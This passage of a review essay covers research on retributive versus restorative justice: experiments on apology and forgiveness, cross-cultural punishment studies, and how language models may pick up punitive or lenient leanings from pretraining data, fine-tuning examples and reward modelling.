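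In one experiment, 138 Australian students read a report about a student who had lied about a family illness and tricked a partner into doing both halves of an assignment. The penalty was always unpaid work recruiting new students. In one version a university official imposed it, in another the two students talked but couldn't agree, and in a third they agreed on what had been wrong and what the penalty should be. Some participants had first written about what they had in common with other students at the university, and others about what made them different. The first group rated the agreed penalty 4.96 out of 7 for justice, compared with 3.79 for the imposed one and 3.64 when the talks had failed. The second group rated all three about the same. Giving both sides a say didn't help by itself, so the benefit seems to have come from reaching an agreement.

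In another experiment, 152 students imagined owning a catering company and catching an employee stealing. When the thief was one of their regular staff rather than a temporary worker from another firm, they supported restorative justice more (5.52 against 5.13 out of 7) and retributive justice less (3.67 against 4.38). They considered the theft equally serious in both cases.

Wenzel and colleagues have a reasonable account of why people want repair with insiders, but not of why they punish outsiders more. Theft by a regular employee made people sadder than theft by an outsider, and this sadness statistically explained their greater interest in restoration. Concern about shared values explained a little of it. But contrary to the theory, people felt slightly more demeaned by the regular employee than by the outsider, and they were no angrier at the outsider.

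### When apologies count as punishment

In the catering experiments, support for retributive justice had almost no relationship with support for restorative justice. The correlation was 0.03 in one study and 0.08 in another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes*, Li, Leidner and Fernandez-Campos (2019) found a correlation of 0.74.

In one study, 246 Jewish Israelis read an invented news story about soldiers torturing civilian prisoners during the 1973 Yom Kippur War. In one version the soldiers were Israeli and the prisoners Syrian, and in the other the roles were reversed. Participants then rated how far justice required punishing the country responsible, and how far it required an apology, financial compensation or agreement on shared values. Li and colleagues found that answers about apologies and compensation grouped with those about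 punishment, and only the two questions about shared values formed a separate group. A study of 464 Americans, about prisoner abuse involving Iran, found a correlation of 0.65 and the same grouping.

Some of the 0.74 probably reflects loyalty. On the combined scale of punishment, apology and compensation, Israelis averaged 6.97 out of 9 when their own side were the victims and 2.74 when their own side were the torturers. Pooling people who want all three from the other country with people who want none of them from their own will make any two demands look related. Loyalty is less likely to explain the American result, because only Americans who identified strongly with their country went easier on it, while those who identified weakly were harsher on it.

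The kind of offender may also matter. An apology from a colleague can restore a working relationship, but a state that apologises to an enemy and pays reparations admits guilt and loses face, which is close to what Wenzel and colleagues say punishment does. A questionnaire that scores every request for an apology as restorative would misclassify many of these participants.

### What makes people forgive

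Apology and remorse have the most consistent effects on how people treat a wrongdoer. Gromet and Darley cite several earlier experiments in which people gave milder punishments to offenders who apologised or seemed remorseful, though milder punishment is not the same as forgiveness. One likely reason is that remorse suggests the offender understands the wrong and is less likely to repeat it. Consistent with this, students in their own research thought that serious offenders who had reached an agreement with the victim were easier to rehabilitate than those who hadn't (4.98 against 4.30 out of 7). One student assumed that an offender in a failed conference lacked remorse, although the report described him as willing to reach an agreement.

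People also have more reason to forgive someone they will need again. In *To punish or repair?*, Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2012) propose that people who hear about a crime make two separate estimates, using mental mechanisms that evolved for life in small societies. They estimate how serious the crime is, which determines how strongly they react, and how valuable the offender is likely to be as a future associate, which influences whether they prefer punishment or repair. This could also explain the catering results, since a permanent employee is worth more to the owner than a temporary one. In a related experiment by Wenzel and colleagues with 83 students, participants who imagined a close-knit company were more willing to forgive the thief and much more likely to demand an apology. The researchers recognised that these participants may just have wanted to stay on good terms with their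 staff.

In *On the relationship between justice and forgiveness*, Wenzel and Okimoto (2013) asked people to recall real wrongs in one study and to respond to imagined ones in two more. People forgave more when they felt that justice had been restored. Seeking agreement with the offender generally promoted forgiveness, but punishment did not.

Victims also have a reputational reason not to punish. Heffner and FeldmanHall had 200 people pick partners for a game that depended on trust, knowing only how each candidate had usually responded to unfair splits. Participants chose victims who had accepted an unfair split in 73% of the pairings, but chose bystanders who had accepted one on somebody else's behalf in only 45%. A victim who accepts unfair treatment may look generous, while a bystander who accepts it for someone else can seem to condone it. This fits the common view that only the victim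 can forgive.

### Young children

Children respond to apologies from an early age. *Young Children's Understanding of Restorative Justice* (Zhou and Wong, 2021) reviews a study in which four-year-olds were more forgiving of a wrongdoer who had apologised. In the same research, five-year-olds were more forgiving of a remorseful wrongdoer even without an explicit apology. In another study, six- and seven-year-olds felt less bad when the offender made up for the loss.

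Zhou and Wong read picture books to 193 Chinese children aged about five or eight. In each story, one animal unintentionally wronged another by taking its property or causing it harm. The children ranked four responses: an apology, repairing the damage, criticism and prison. Repairing the damage was the first choice of 45% of the children and an apology of 44%, while 85% ranked prison last. None of the eight-year-olds ranked prison first or second, but 14% of the five-year-olds did.

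Sympathy changed these rankings. Children who learned that the victim was an orphan ranked prison higher and apology lower, while those who learned that the wrongdoer was an orphan ranked apology higher. The wrongs were unintentional, so the children had less reason to blame anyone and might have been harsher about a deliberate theft.

Other research gives conflicting results. Zhou and Wong cite one study in which American children aged six to nine preferred punishment to restoration, and another in which Chinese children aged three to six preferred restoration. The two groups differed in age as well as country, so culture is only one possible explanation.

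## How do intuitions about punishment and repair differ between societies?

The Princeton students who sentenced embezzlers and the men in Zurich who paid for hidden punishments came from a small part of the world. Their judgments could reflect human psychology in general or only the habits of the places where psychologists most often work. The raters whose preferences train language models also come from particular places, so whether such judgments are universal or local affects what a model can learn from them.

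Societies can agree on which offences are worse but disagree on how to respond to them. Two societies might both consider burglary worse than theft, yet one might punish burglars far more heavily, or prefer payment to prison. The evidence for agreement is much stronger for the ranking of offences than for the size of the penalty or the kind of response.

### Agreement about which wrongs are worse

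*Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) argues that people share intuitions about the core of criminal law, defined as physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each offender deserved. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports their agreement as a Kendall's W of 0.95, where 1 means everyone produced the same order and 0 means there was no agreement. People agree about as much when they compare the brightness of groups of spots. Travel magazine readers ranking eight destinations typically reach 0.52, and economists ranking the top 20 journals in their own field reached 0.095.

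Jones and colleagues draw on other research to support their claim that people in different cultures rank the acts in a similar order. This research includes Graeme Newman's 1976 comparison of six cultures, which found general agreement in the rankings across countries.

Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, object that the method was designed to leave out the disputed aspects of core offences. Nearly everyone thinks punching a stranger is worse than stealing his hat, but people may disagree about whether an insult excuses the punch. Braman and colleagues accept that the psychological mechanisms behind these judgments are largely universal, but argue that the judgments themselves vary significantly between cultural groups. Both sides agree that, outside the core, people also disagree about whether some conduct should be a crime at all. The 0.95 is therefore good evidence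 of agreement about clear cases of serious wrongs, but we can infer little from it about other cases.

### Modern readers and ancient laws

People in modern countries watch the same films and trade with one another, so they might agree because they have influenced each other. In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick describe a 2020 experiment that tried to avoid this problem by using laws participants were unlikely to know. According to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, people from the United States and India each rated offences from one of three legal codes: the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old; the Chinese Tang Code, about 1,400 years old; and the modern criminal code of Pennsylvania.

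Participants saw the offences but not the penalties. The offences from Eshnunna included biting out another man's eye, seizing a boat by fraud, and failing to control an aggressive ox that then killed a slave. Some participants set fines and others set prison terms. The offences they considered more serious tended to carry heavier penalties in the original code. In an article for The Conversation, *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature*, the researchers call the match substantial but not perfect.

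The clearest mismatch concerned a master who kills a slave who has committed no offence. The Tang Code punished this with a year of penal servitude, which the master could avoid by paying 20 copper chin. Beating someone to death in a brawl was punished by strangulation or a fine of 120 chin. Modern participants considered killing the slave very serious. Sznycer and Patrick suggest that the human sense of justice combines universal principles with details that people fill in locally. That may be right, but in this case the local details determined whose death counted as a grave wrong.

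Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025) ran a similar study of compensation in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*. They asked 614 people in the United States and India about losing more than 30 body parts and functions, such as a foot, a canine tooth or the hearing in one ear. One group rated how hard life would be after each loss, another how angry they would be with an acquaintance who recklessly caused the loss, and a third how much an employee should receive if it happened at work. The researchers compared the answers with modern workers' compensation laws from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and with two medieval codes from Kent and Gotland.

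The ratings broadly followed all five codes. The sums Americans chose correlated at 0.86 with Indiana's actual benefits, and the sums Indians chose correlated at 0.82. These correlations are impressive, but agreement is easier to reach about body parts because anyone can tell that losing an eye is worse than losing a toe, while broken promises and insults have no such common measure.

### What a ranking leaves open

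Jones and colleagues distinguish between ranking offenders and setting the maximum penalty. Every society has to set a penalty for the worst case, such as death, life in prison or fifteen years, before it can arrange the other cases below it. Suppose one country gives a thief one year in prison, a burglar three and a murderer fifteen, while another gives the thief five years, the burglar twenty and the murderer death. Kendall's W for the two countries would be 1, because it measures only agreement in ranking and both rank the offenders in the same order.

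They argue that once a society has set its maximum sentence, the ranking of crimes largely determines the individual sentences, because many distinguishable cases have to fit into a limited range. This also requires an assumption about how far apart the sentences are, since two countries with the same fifteen-year maximum could give the burglar three years or ten without changing the order. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson likewise says that people agree about relative blameworthiness but not about the specific sentence for each case. A language model could rank crimes as people do and still recommend sentences that almost everybody would consider far too long.

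A shared ranking is even weaker evidence that societies respond to wrongs in the same way. Jones and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people from different cultures might agree on how serious an act is but disagree about how to punish it and whether the state, the family or someone else should do so. For example, Indiana's injury law pays benefits to the injured worker, while the medieval law of Gotland fined whoever caused the injury, yet both fit the same ordering of body parts.

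The 2020 experiment was unlikely to find such differences because of how Sznycer and Patrick chose the ancient codes. They needed penalties they could place on a single scale, so they ruled out codes that mixed penalties with no common measure, such as exile and burning. They chose Eshnunna's code because enough of its surviving offences carried fines. This was a sensible way to test whether people agree about how serious offences are, but it excluded the codes most likely to show that they disagree about what to do with offenders.

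### Paying to punish in fifteen populations

The best-known evidence of variation comes from games played for real money. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. The stake in each game was a day's local wage, and players were anonymous and played only once.

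In the third-party punishment game, one player divides a stake with a second player, who can't respond. A third player receives half as much as the stake and can pay a fifth of that to punish the first. If the stake is $100 and the first player gives away $10, punishment reduces the first player's money from $90 to $60 and the third player's from $50 to $40.

In every population, observers punished more often as the division became less equal, but the share who punished varied greatly. When the first player gave nothing, about two-thirds of all observers paid to punish, compared with around 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Differences between populations accounted for 38% of the variation in how small a gift observers would leave unpunished. Age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth explained only 11%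 on their own, so the populations didn't differ simply because some were richer or better educated.

Victims also varied in how readily they punished. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject an offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Overall, 56.5% rejected an offer of a tenth of the stake, but fewer than 15% did so in five populations, including the Samburu, who are herders in Kenya, and the Tsimane.

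Some people also rejected offers of more than half the stake. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, rejections became more common as offers rose above half, and in two populations at least half the sample turned down the entire stake. Henrich and colleagues think confusion is an unlikely explanation, since players had to pass test questions and researchers had seen the same behaviour in Russia and China. These rejections are a problem for any account in which people punish only selfishness, because the players gave up money to penalise someone who had been generous to them.

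In populations where observers punished more, people also tended to give more in a separate game in which nobody could punish them. Henrich and colleagues interpret this as support for theories in which punishment and generosity evolved together, but a correlation across so few populations can't establish how that happened.

These comparisons leave out American students because people's behaviour in such games keeps changing until their mid-twenties. If a study compares students in one country with adults in another, a difference caused by age may therefore look like a cultural one. A Hadza observer who kept the money may also have wanted to respond in a way that neither this game nor the one in Zurich allowed.

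Social learning probably explains some of the differences. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The study found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and how social norms influence it. Children everywhere may be ready to learn when to punish, but grow up with different rules.

### How much intention counts

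Cushman's figures for how much intentions and outcomes affect blame may not hold everywhere. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small-scale societies with Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Europe. Participants judged vignettes about theft, violence, poisoned water and forbidden food, in which a person acted either deliberately or by accident. Other vignettes varied one man's reason for hitting another.

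Across the ten societies combined, people judged deliberate acts about five times as severely as accidental ones, according to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Hadza and the Himba, two African populations. People in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse for violence, theft or poisoning, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some, people judged a man who put insecticide in the water because he thought it was safe almost as bad as one who knew it was poison.

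Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, reject the idea that some cultures don't care what wrongdoers are thinking, although Barrett led the original study. They point out that every society in that study accepted some reasons for hitting a person, including self-defence. Differences in how societies judged particular scenarios also accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in the general weight they gave to intention. For example, people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything in the supply. They could give carelessness as much weight as people in Los Angeles do, but expect more care around a well.

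Historical records suggest a similar pattern. Barrett and Saxe discuss a study in which Curtin and colleagues searched descriptions of 146 societies. Of the 38 with enough information, 16 had some rule of strict liability, under which a harm led to the same penalty or payment whether or not it was deliberate. But these rules usually concerned killing, and most of the societies distinguished accidents from deliberate harm in other matters. American law also makes people who keep wild animals strictly liable for the injuries the animals cause. In one experiment, American students judged a truck driver's accident by a stricter standard when the trip was for business.

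The Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey studied their legal disputes and conversations with children, and found that the Ku Waru talk about lying and deceit more than comparable North American families do. They seem to distrust what people say about their intentions rather than consider intentions unimportant. A survey that asked only whether intentions matter could easily misrepresent their views.

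How strongly people condemn a wrong also depends on who suffers it and where, even in societies that otherwise have little in common. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* presents evidence from five small-scale and two large-scale societies that adults object less to wrongs that happened long ago or far away, or that local authorities consider acceptable.

### Confronting, avoiding and gossiping

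Most everyday wrongs never reach a court, and people rarely pay to reduce a stranger's earnings. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey about milder responses, taken by 22,863 people, 18,091 of them students. Participants rated several responses to someone who depleted a shared resource and to four people who behaved out of place, such as by singing in a library or listening to music through headphones at a funeral. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The table gives each response's average rating across countries and the correlation between a country's rating and its median income.

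| Response | Average rating | Correlation with income |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | −0.67 |

The rating for physical confrontation isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from two separate scenarios, in one of which a man attacked someone who had insulted his mother.

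Nearly everywhere, people considered angry remarks, gossip and avoidance more appropriate when the original behaviour was worse. But the highest-rated response was doing nothing in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. In Thailand, the highest-rated sanction was avoiding the person.

People in richer countries approved less of physical confrontation and avoidance but more of gossip. This was surprising because gossip and avoidance both let people express disapproval without a fight. In countries where people accepted physical confrontation, they tended to disapprove of gossip, with a correlation of −0.72 across countries after the researchers accounted for attitudes to doing nothing. Their method of adjusting the ratings slightly exaggerates such contrasts, but probably not enough to explain one this large. A country can therefore seem more or less punitive than another depending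 on which response researchers ask about.

Because students might not represent their countries, Eriksson and colleagues also surveyed non-students in 31 countries and, in ten countries, students from more than one city. Differences within countries were usually much smaller than differences between them. However, nearly all the data came from cities with universities, so the survey can't show whether people in rural areas would agree with the students. It also dealt with minor misbehaviour and didn't cover apologies or repayment.

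### Everyday wrongs in 44 countries

A newer survey found much smaller differences between countries. For *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) recruited 8,917 adults through a commercial survey company. Participants read ten vignettes about ordinary wrongs, such as keeping extra change or denting a parked car and driving away, and rated how much each wrongdoer deserved punishment. They also rated statements such as "People have complete free will".

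People who believed more strongly in free will were more punitive, as a retributivist might expect, since someone who could have done otherwise seems to deserve blame. The association was small. Within countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief went with a rise of 0.11 points on the seven-point punishment scale, compared with 0.18 for the importance of religion. Walton and colleagues measured both attitudes at the same time, so they can't show that one causes the other.

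Only about 6% of the variation left after accounting for these factors was between countries. Differences among people within a country were far larger than differences between country averages. The 6% excludes differences already explained by average belief in free will, so the full share could be somewhat larger.

This is far below the 38% that Henrich and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. An online panel in 44 countries samples people who use the internet and answer surveys, whereas Henrich and colleagues sought out populations with very different ways of life. Their participants also had to give up money rather than choose a point on a scale. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to differences between internet users, and the larger one to how far societies can diverge.

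Walton and colleagues also warn against ranking countries by their average scores, because their tests suggested that people in different countries may use the scales differently. The same score may therefore reflect different attitudes. They found no significant link between a country's average belief in free will and its support for the death penalty, but they had too few countries to rule out a link.

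There is less evidence about whether people's motives for punishing are the same everywhere. Liu, Zhao and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of personal psychological motivation and social psychological motivation of Retaliatory Justice*, collected 497 responses from six universities in Xi'an, China. Outrage predicted how severely participants wanted to punish, while concern with deterrence had no significant effect by itself. This resembles the Princeton results and extends them to another country, but the participants were again students, all in one city.

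### Payment and the threat of revenge

Many societies have settled serious wrongs with payments. Wee and colleagues list examples of families paying for a death or injury among the Nuer of South Sudan, the Enga of Papua New Guinea, tribal Montenegrins, the Anglo-Saxons and others. In Frisia around 785, the payment for a skull injury rose with its depth, from 12 solidi if it pierced the bone to 18 if it reached the membrane underneath and 24 if the brain showed.

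These payments compensated the victim's family, but they often worked because the alternative was a feud. A payment made to prevent a revenge killing need not involve an apology or any agreement about what was wrong, so calling these payments restorative justice can romanticise them. In many societies with blood revenge, a family could retaliate for a killing even if it was an accident or self-defence. Whole families could also be liable. Curtin and colleagues found evidence of collective guilt in 45 of the 71 societies they could classify, and a retributivist would object to penalising relatives who had done nothing.

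The Enga village courts come closer to the restorative ideal. According to Barrett and Saxe, these courts handle marital and property disputes to restore peace in the community. The offender's family and neighbours usually help with the payment, and the courts disregard intention for accidents and first offences. Repeat offenders don't get this help, and the courts hand serious or persistent cases to the formal justice system, which requires evidence of intent. The Enga therefore use repair for people who have to go on living together, and punishment when repair fails. This is similar to the finding about permanent staff and outsiders in the Australian catering experiments.

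Villagers in Madagascar also distinguish between accidental and deliberate harm. Someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken apologises and replaces it, but someone who does it deliberately may have to face a village assembly and pay punitive damages, a sum beyond the cost of the loss. American civil law also separates compensation from punitive damages, and Americans without legal training think accident victims should receive compensation whether or not anyone meant to hurt them.

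### A punitive West?

Among observers, Kenyan farmers were the most willing to pay for punishment, and foragers and small-scale cultivators in Tanzania and Bolivia were the least willing, so non-Western populations were at both extremes. This does not fit well with the idea that Western societies punish while others repair. Neither does the survey of 57 countries, in which people in richer, more individualistic countries were less accepting of physical confrontation. Western countries' large prison systems are a poor measure of what ordinary people would choose, because they also depend on laws, budgets and politics.

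A fair test would let people in many societies choose between punishment, payment and an apology for the same wrong. The games run by Henrich and colleagues and the surveys by Eriksson and Walton and their colleagues didn't offer repair as an option, so they can only show that Western societies aren't consistently more or less punitive than others. The evidence about payment comes mostly from descriptions of particular communities, which show that the practice exists but not how many people prefer it.

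"Western" and "non-Western" are also too broad as categories, and even a single country can be. The Samburu live in the same country as the Gusii and Maragoli, but were among the least willing to reject a low offer. McNamara and colleagues compared Indigenous iTaukei villagers on Yasawa, in Fiji, with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The iTaukei judged accidental harm more harshly than either other group. They were also the most affected by a prompt to consider what the person in the story had been thinking.

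## What can a model learn about justice from human preference data?

People disagree about punishment, so what a model learns from preference data depends on who the raters were and how training combines their choices. It also depends on what the model learned before it saw any ratings.

A model could pick up a punitive or forgiving leaning from its pretraining text, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, the raters' preferences, or the principles the developer writes for it. The clearest experimental evidence is about example answers. Pretraining matters too, although most of the evidence is about values other than justice. Preference data can greatly change a model's opinions under the right conditions, but commonly used datasets seem to change them much less.

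### Opinions in the pretraining text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political opinions in training data with those of the models trained on it. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose developers had published the data. They used language models to estimate whether sampled documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. They then asked the trained models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European questionnaires that help voters choose a party.

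The models' stances and those in their data had an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation is based on only eight policy areas, and none can show that the text caused the opinions. But most of the models showed the pattern before fine-tuning, so example answers and ratings can't be its only source.

One of the eight areas was law and order, which covered policing, criminal justice, public safety and surveillance. The pretraining data showed only a weak stance on it, and so did most of the models. The text may still have contained strong views about punishment, because the researchers subtracted opposing documents from supporting ones, so many harsh texts and many lenient ones could cancel out. A model trained on both could write either kind.

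The stance on law and order was stronger in OLMo 3's preference data than in its pretraining data, but the model trained on those preferences still showed only a weak stance. At every stage of training, the data for the older OLMo 2 included more documents that opposed law-and-order policies than supported them. It is hard to infer much about punitiveness from these results, because someone can want both more police and shorter prison sentences.

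### Example answers set the starting point

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when the opinions expressed in models' answers changed during training. They asked the models 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an early version of ChatGPT. Most of Alpaca was written by a language model as practice in following instructions. Among the examples relevant to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Many of the neutral WildChat examples were refusals to take a side.

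The models' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Most of this increase happened in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca did not become more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 percentage points.

Bhatia and colleagues started from the same model each time and changed only the examples, so their result is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. It is also a warning for developers, because the people who made these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions. A developer who uses examples in which the assistant politely declines to judge the cashier could unintentionally train a model to avoid judging anyone.

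### How a 60% majority becomes a 98% verdict

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the two answers' scores, or rewards, and e is about 2.718. The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability of choosing A gets to 100%.

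Suppose answer A tells the manager to suspend the cashier for two weeks without pay, and answer B suggests a meeting and repayment. If 100 raters come from a group in which 80% prefer the suspension and 100 from a group in which 40% do, then 120 of the 200 raters, or 60%, choose the suspension. The gap that fits this split is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405.

A reward model trained only on the first group's preferences would have scored the suspension 1.386 higher than the meeting, while training only on the second group's would have put the meeting 0.405 higher. When the two groups are pooled, the model scores the suspension 0.405 higher, just as it would if every rater had come from one community split 60 to 40 in favour of suspension. The score therefore doesn't show that most of the second group preferred the meeting.

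The developer then trains the model to give answers with high scores, but subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. Without this penalty, the model might produce strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is a chosen number multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. With only two possible answers, it simplifies to this:

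new odds of A = original odds of A × e^(gap ÷ penalty)

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, its odds were 1 to 1. With a penalty of 1, the new odds are e^0.405, or 1.5 to 1, so the model recommends suspension 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With a penalty of 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large and the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model recommends suspension 98% of the time. The table also shows the results if the original model recommended suspension only 10% of the time.

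| Penalty | Suspension, starting from 50% | Suspension, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The raters' views are the same in every row, but the training procedure amplifies a small difference in score by different amounts. The reward model represents a 60–40 split as a slight advantage for suspension, and training doesn't require the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. When the penalty for departing from the original model is small, the model maximises the total by giving the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

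With a large penalty, by contrast, the trained model stays close to the original. In the top row, a model that initially chose suspension 10% of the time chooses it 14% of the time after training, although 60% of raters preferred it. Developers tend to use small penalties. Bhatia and colleagues followed common practice and used 0.05 for one method and 0.1 for another.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme version of this imbalance. It shows mathematically that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference optimisation with a reward model, can in certain cases increase the imbalance until the model always gives one answer and never the other. This can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so collecting more accurate ratings wouldn't solve it.

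A model can be right to give the same recommendation every time, since a fair manager would also treat similar thefts alike rather than suspend six cashiers in ten at random. But someone who gets that firm recommendation can't tell whether 60% or 99% of raters agreed with it.

The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best possible balance, which real training may not do. It shows how strongly a modest majority could affect a model, but doesn't measure the effect that any particular dataset has had.

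### Who the raters are

The 80% and 40% groups are invented, but a developer with real data might be unable to find such groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public collections of preference data. The oldest, HH-RLHF, comes from the AI company Anthropic and contains choices between answers judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. The newest, Community Alignment, is introduced in the paper itself.

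| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

HH-RLHF doesn't identify which rater made which choice, so nobody can check whether its raters split into punitive and lenient groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to the participant's anonymised profile. Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers came from many countries and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. The researchers asked them to discuss values and controversial subjects with language models, which makes disagreements about punishment more likely to appear.

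The raters for Community Alignment came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see when a question divides people. Raters also explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons. These explanations could help developers distinguish a rater who thinks a thief deserves another chance from one who just liked the tone of the answer.

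These are large improvements, but the raters still don't represent humanity as a whole. Data-labelling companies and crowdwork sites recruit people who do paid tasks online. In the 44-country survey of everyday wrongs, people like these differed far more within countries than between them, so a varied pool from a few countries might capture much of their disagreement. But that pool would probably miss the views of people like the Hadza and Tsimane, who were among the least willing to pay for punishment.

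Even a perfectly representative group can only choose among the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and showed them answers written to express different values. Some answers were more traditional or more secular, for example, while others emphasised security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

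Preference data usually comes from raters choosing among answers written by models, so the similarity of those answers limits what raters can express. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model leaned towards tradition or security. Training on the original answers in the PRISM dataset barely moved models towards any chosen set of values, even though 21 models had written those answers.

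To address this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned with those answers expressed the chosen values better than the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. Another language model judged the comparisons and also chose the preferred answers for training, so the result shows that the values became learnable but doesn't show whether people liked the answers.

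None of these values was about punishment, but the same thing could happen in the cashier example. If both answers recommend a calm conversation, a rater who favours suspension still has to pick one, and the developer would record another vote for conversation. Psychologists made a similar mistake when they let people punish a selfish player but gave them no way to compensate the victim.

### How much of the data concerns justice

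*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out what values preference data contain. Five researchers read 6,501 items from HH-RLHF and assigned each to one of seven categories. The smallest category, justice and human or animal rights, had 203 items, or 3.12%. The two largest, information seeking and wisdom or knowledge, accounted for about two-thirds of the items.

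The label "justice and rights" was also broad, covering fairness, privacy, freedom, the treatment of animals and restitution for past misdeeds. Its examples included someone who wanted to buy a slave and someone who saw nothing wrong with hitting a dog. A conversation in which someone planned to rob a dentist was instead labeled as duty and accountability. The 3.12% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the data concerns crime or punishment.

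Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset. It assigned the justice label to 1.76% of the answers that raters chose and 1.76% of those they rejected, or roughly 3,000 of the about 169,000 answers in each group.

The percentages match because the two answers in a pair respond to the same conversation and usually share a subject. If one answer suggests calling the police about a theft and the other suggests talking to the thief, both could get the justice label. *Value Imprint* counts subjects, so it doesn't show whether the raters favoured retributive or restorative responses. To find out, someone would have to compare the content of the chosen and rejected answers pair by pair.

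### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so some of the reward model's judgments may come from pretraining rather than from the raters.

Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

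Similar differences appeared across 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care and loyalty lower. The differences were less consistent when the question asked for something bad.

The study shows that pretraining can affect which values score well, but it didn't test punitiveness. We therefore can't conclude that a Llama-based reward model would favour suspending the cashier and a Gemma-based one would favour a meeting. Scoring single words is very different from deciding how to respond to a theft, and people can appeal to fairness when asking for either repayment or punishment.

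Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, using the same data and settings for each starting model. This time they measured the models' scores for words about individual achievement and words about relationships. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training, and removing most of it seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, remained different from both even with that much data. Reward models that another team had built with a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

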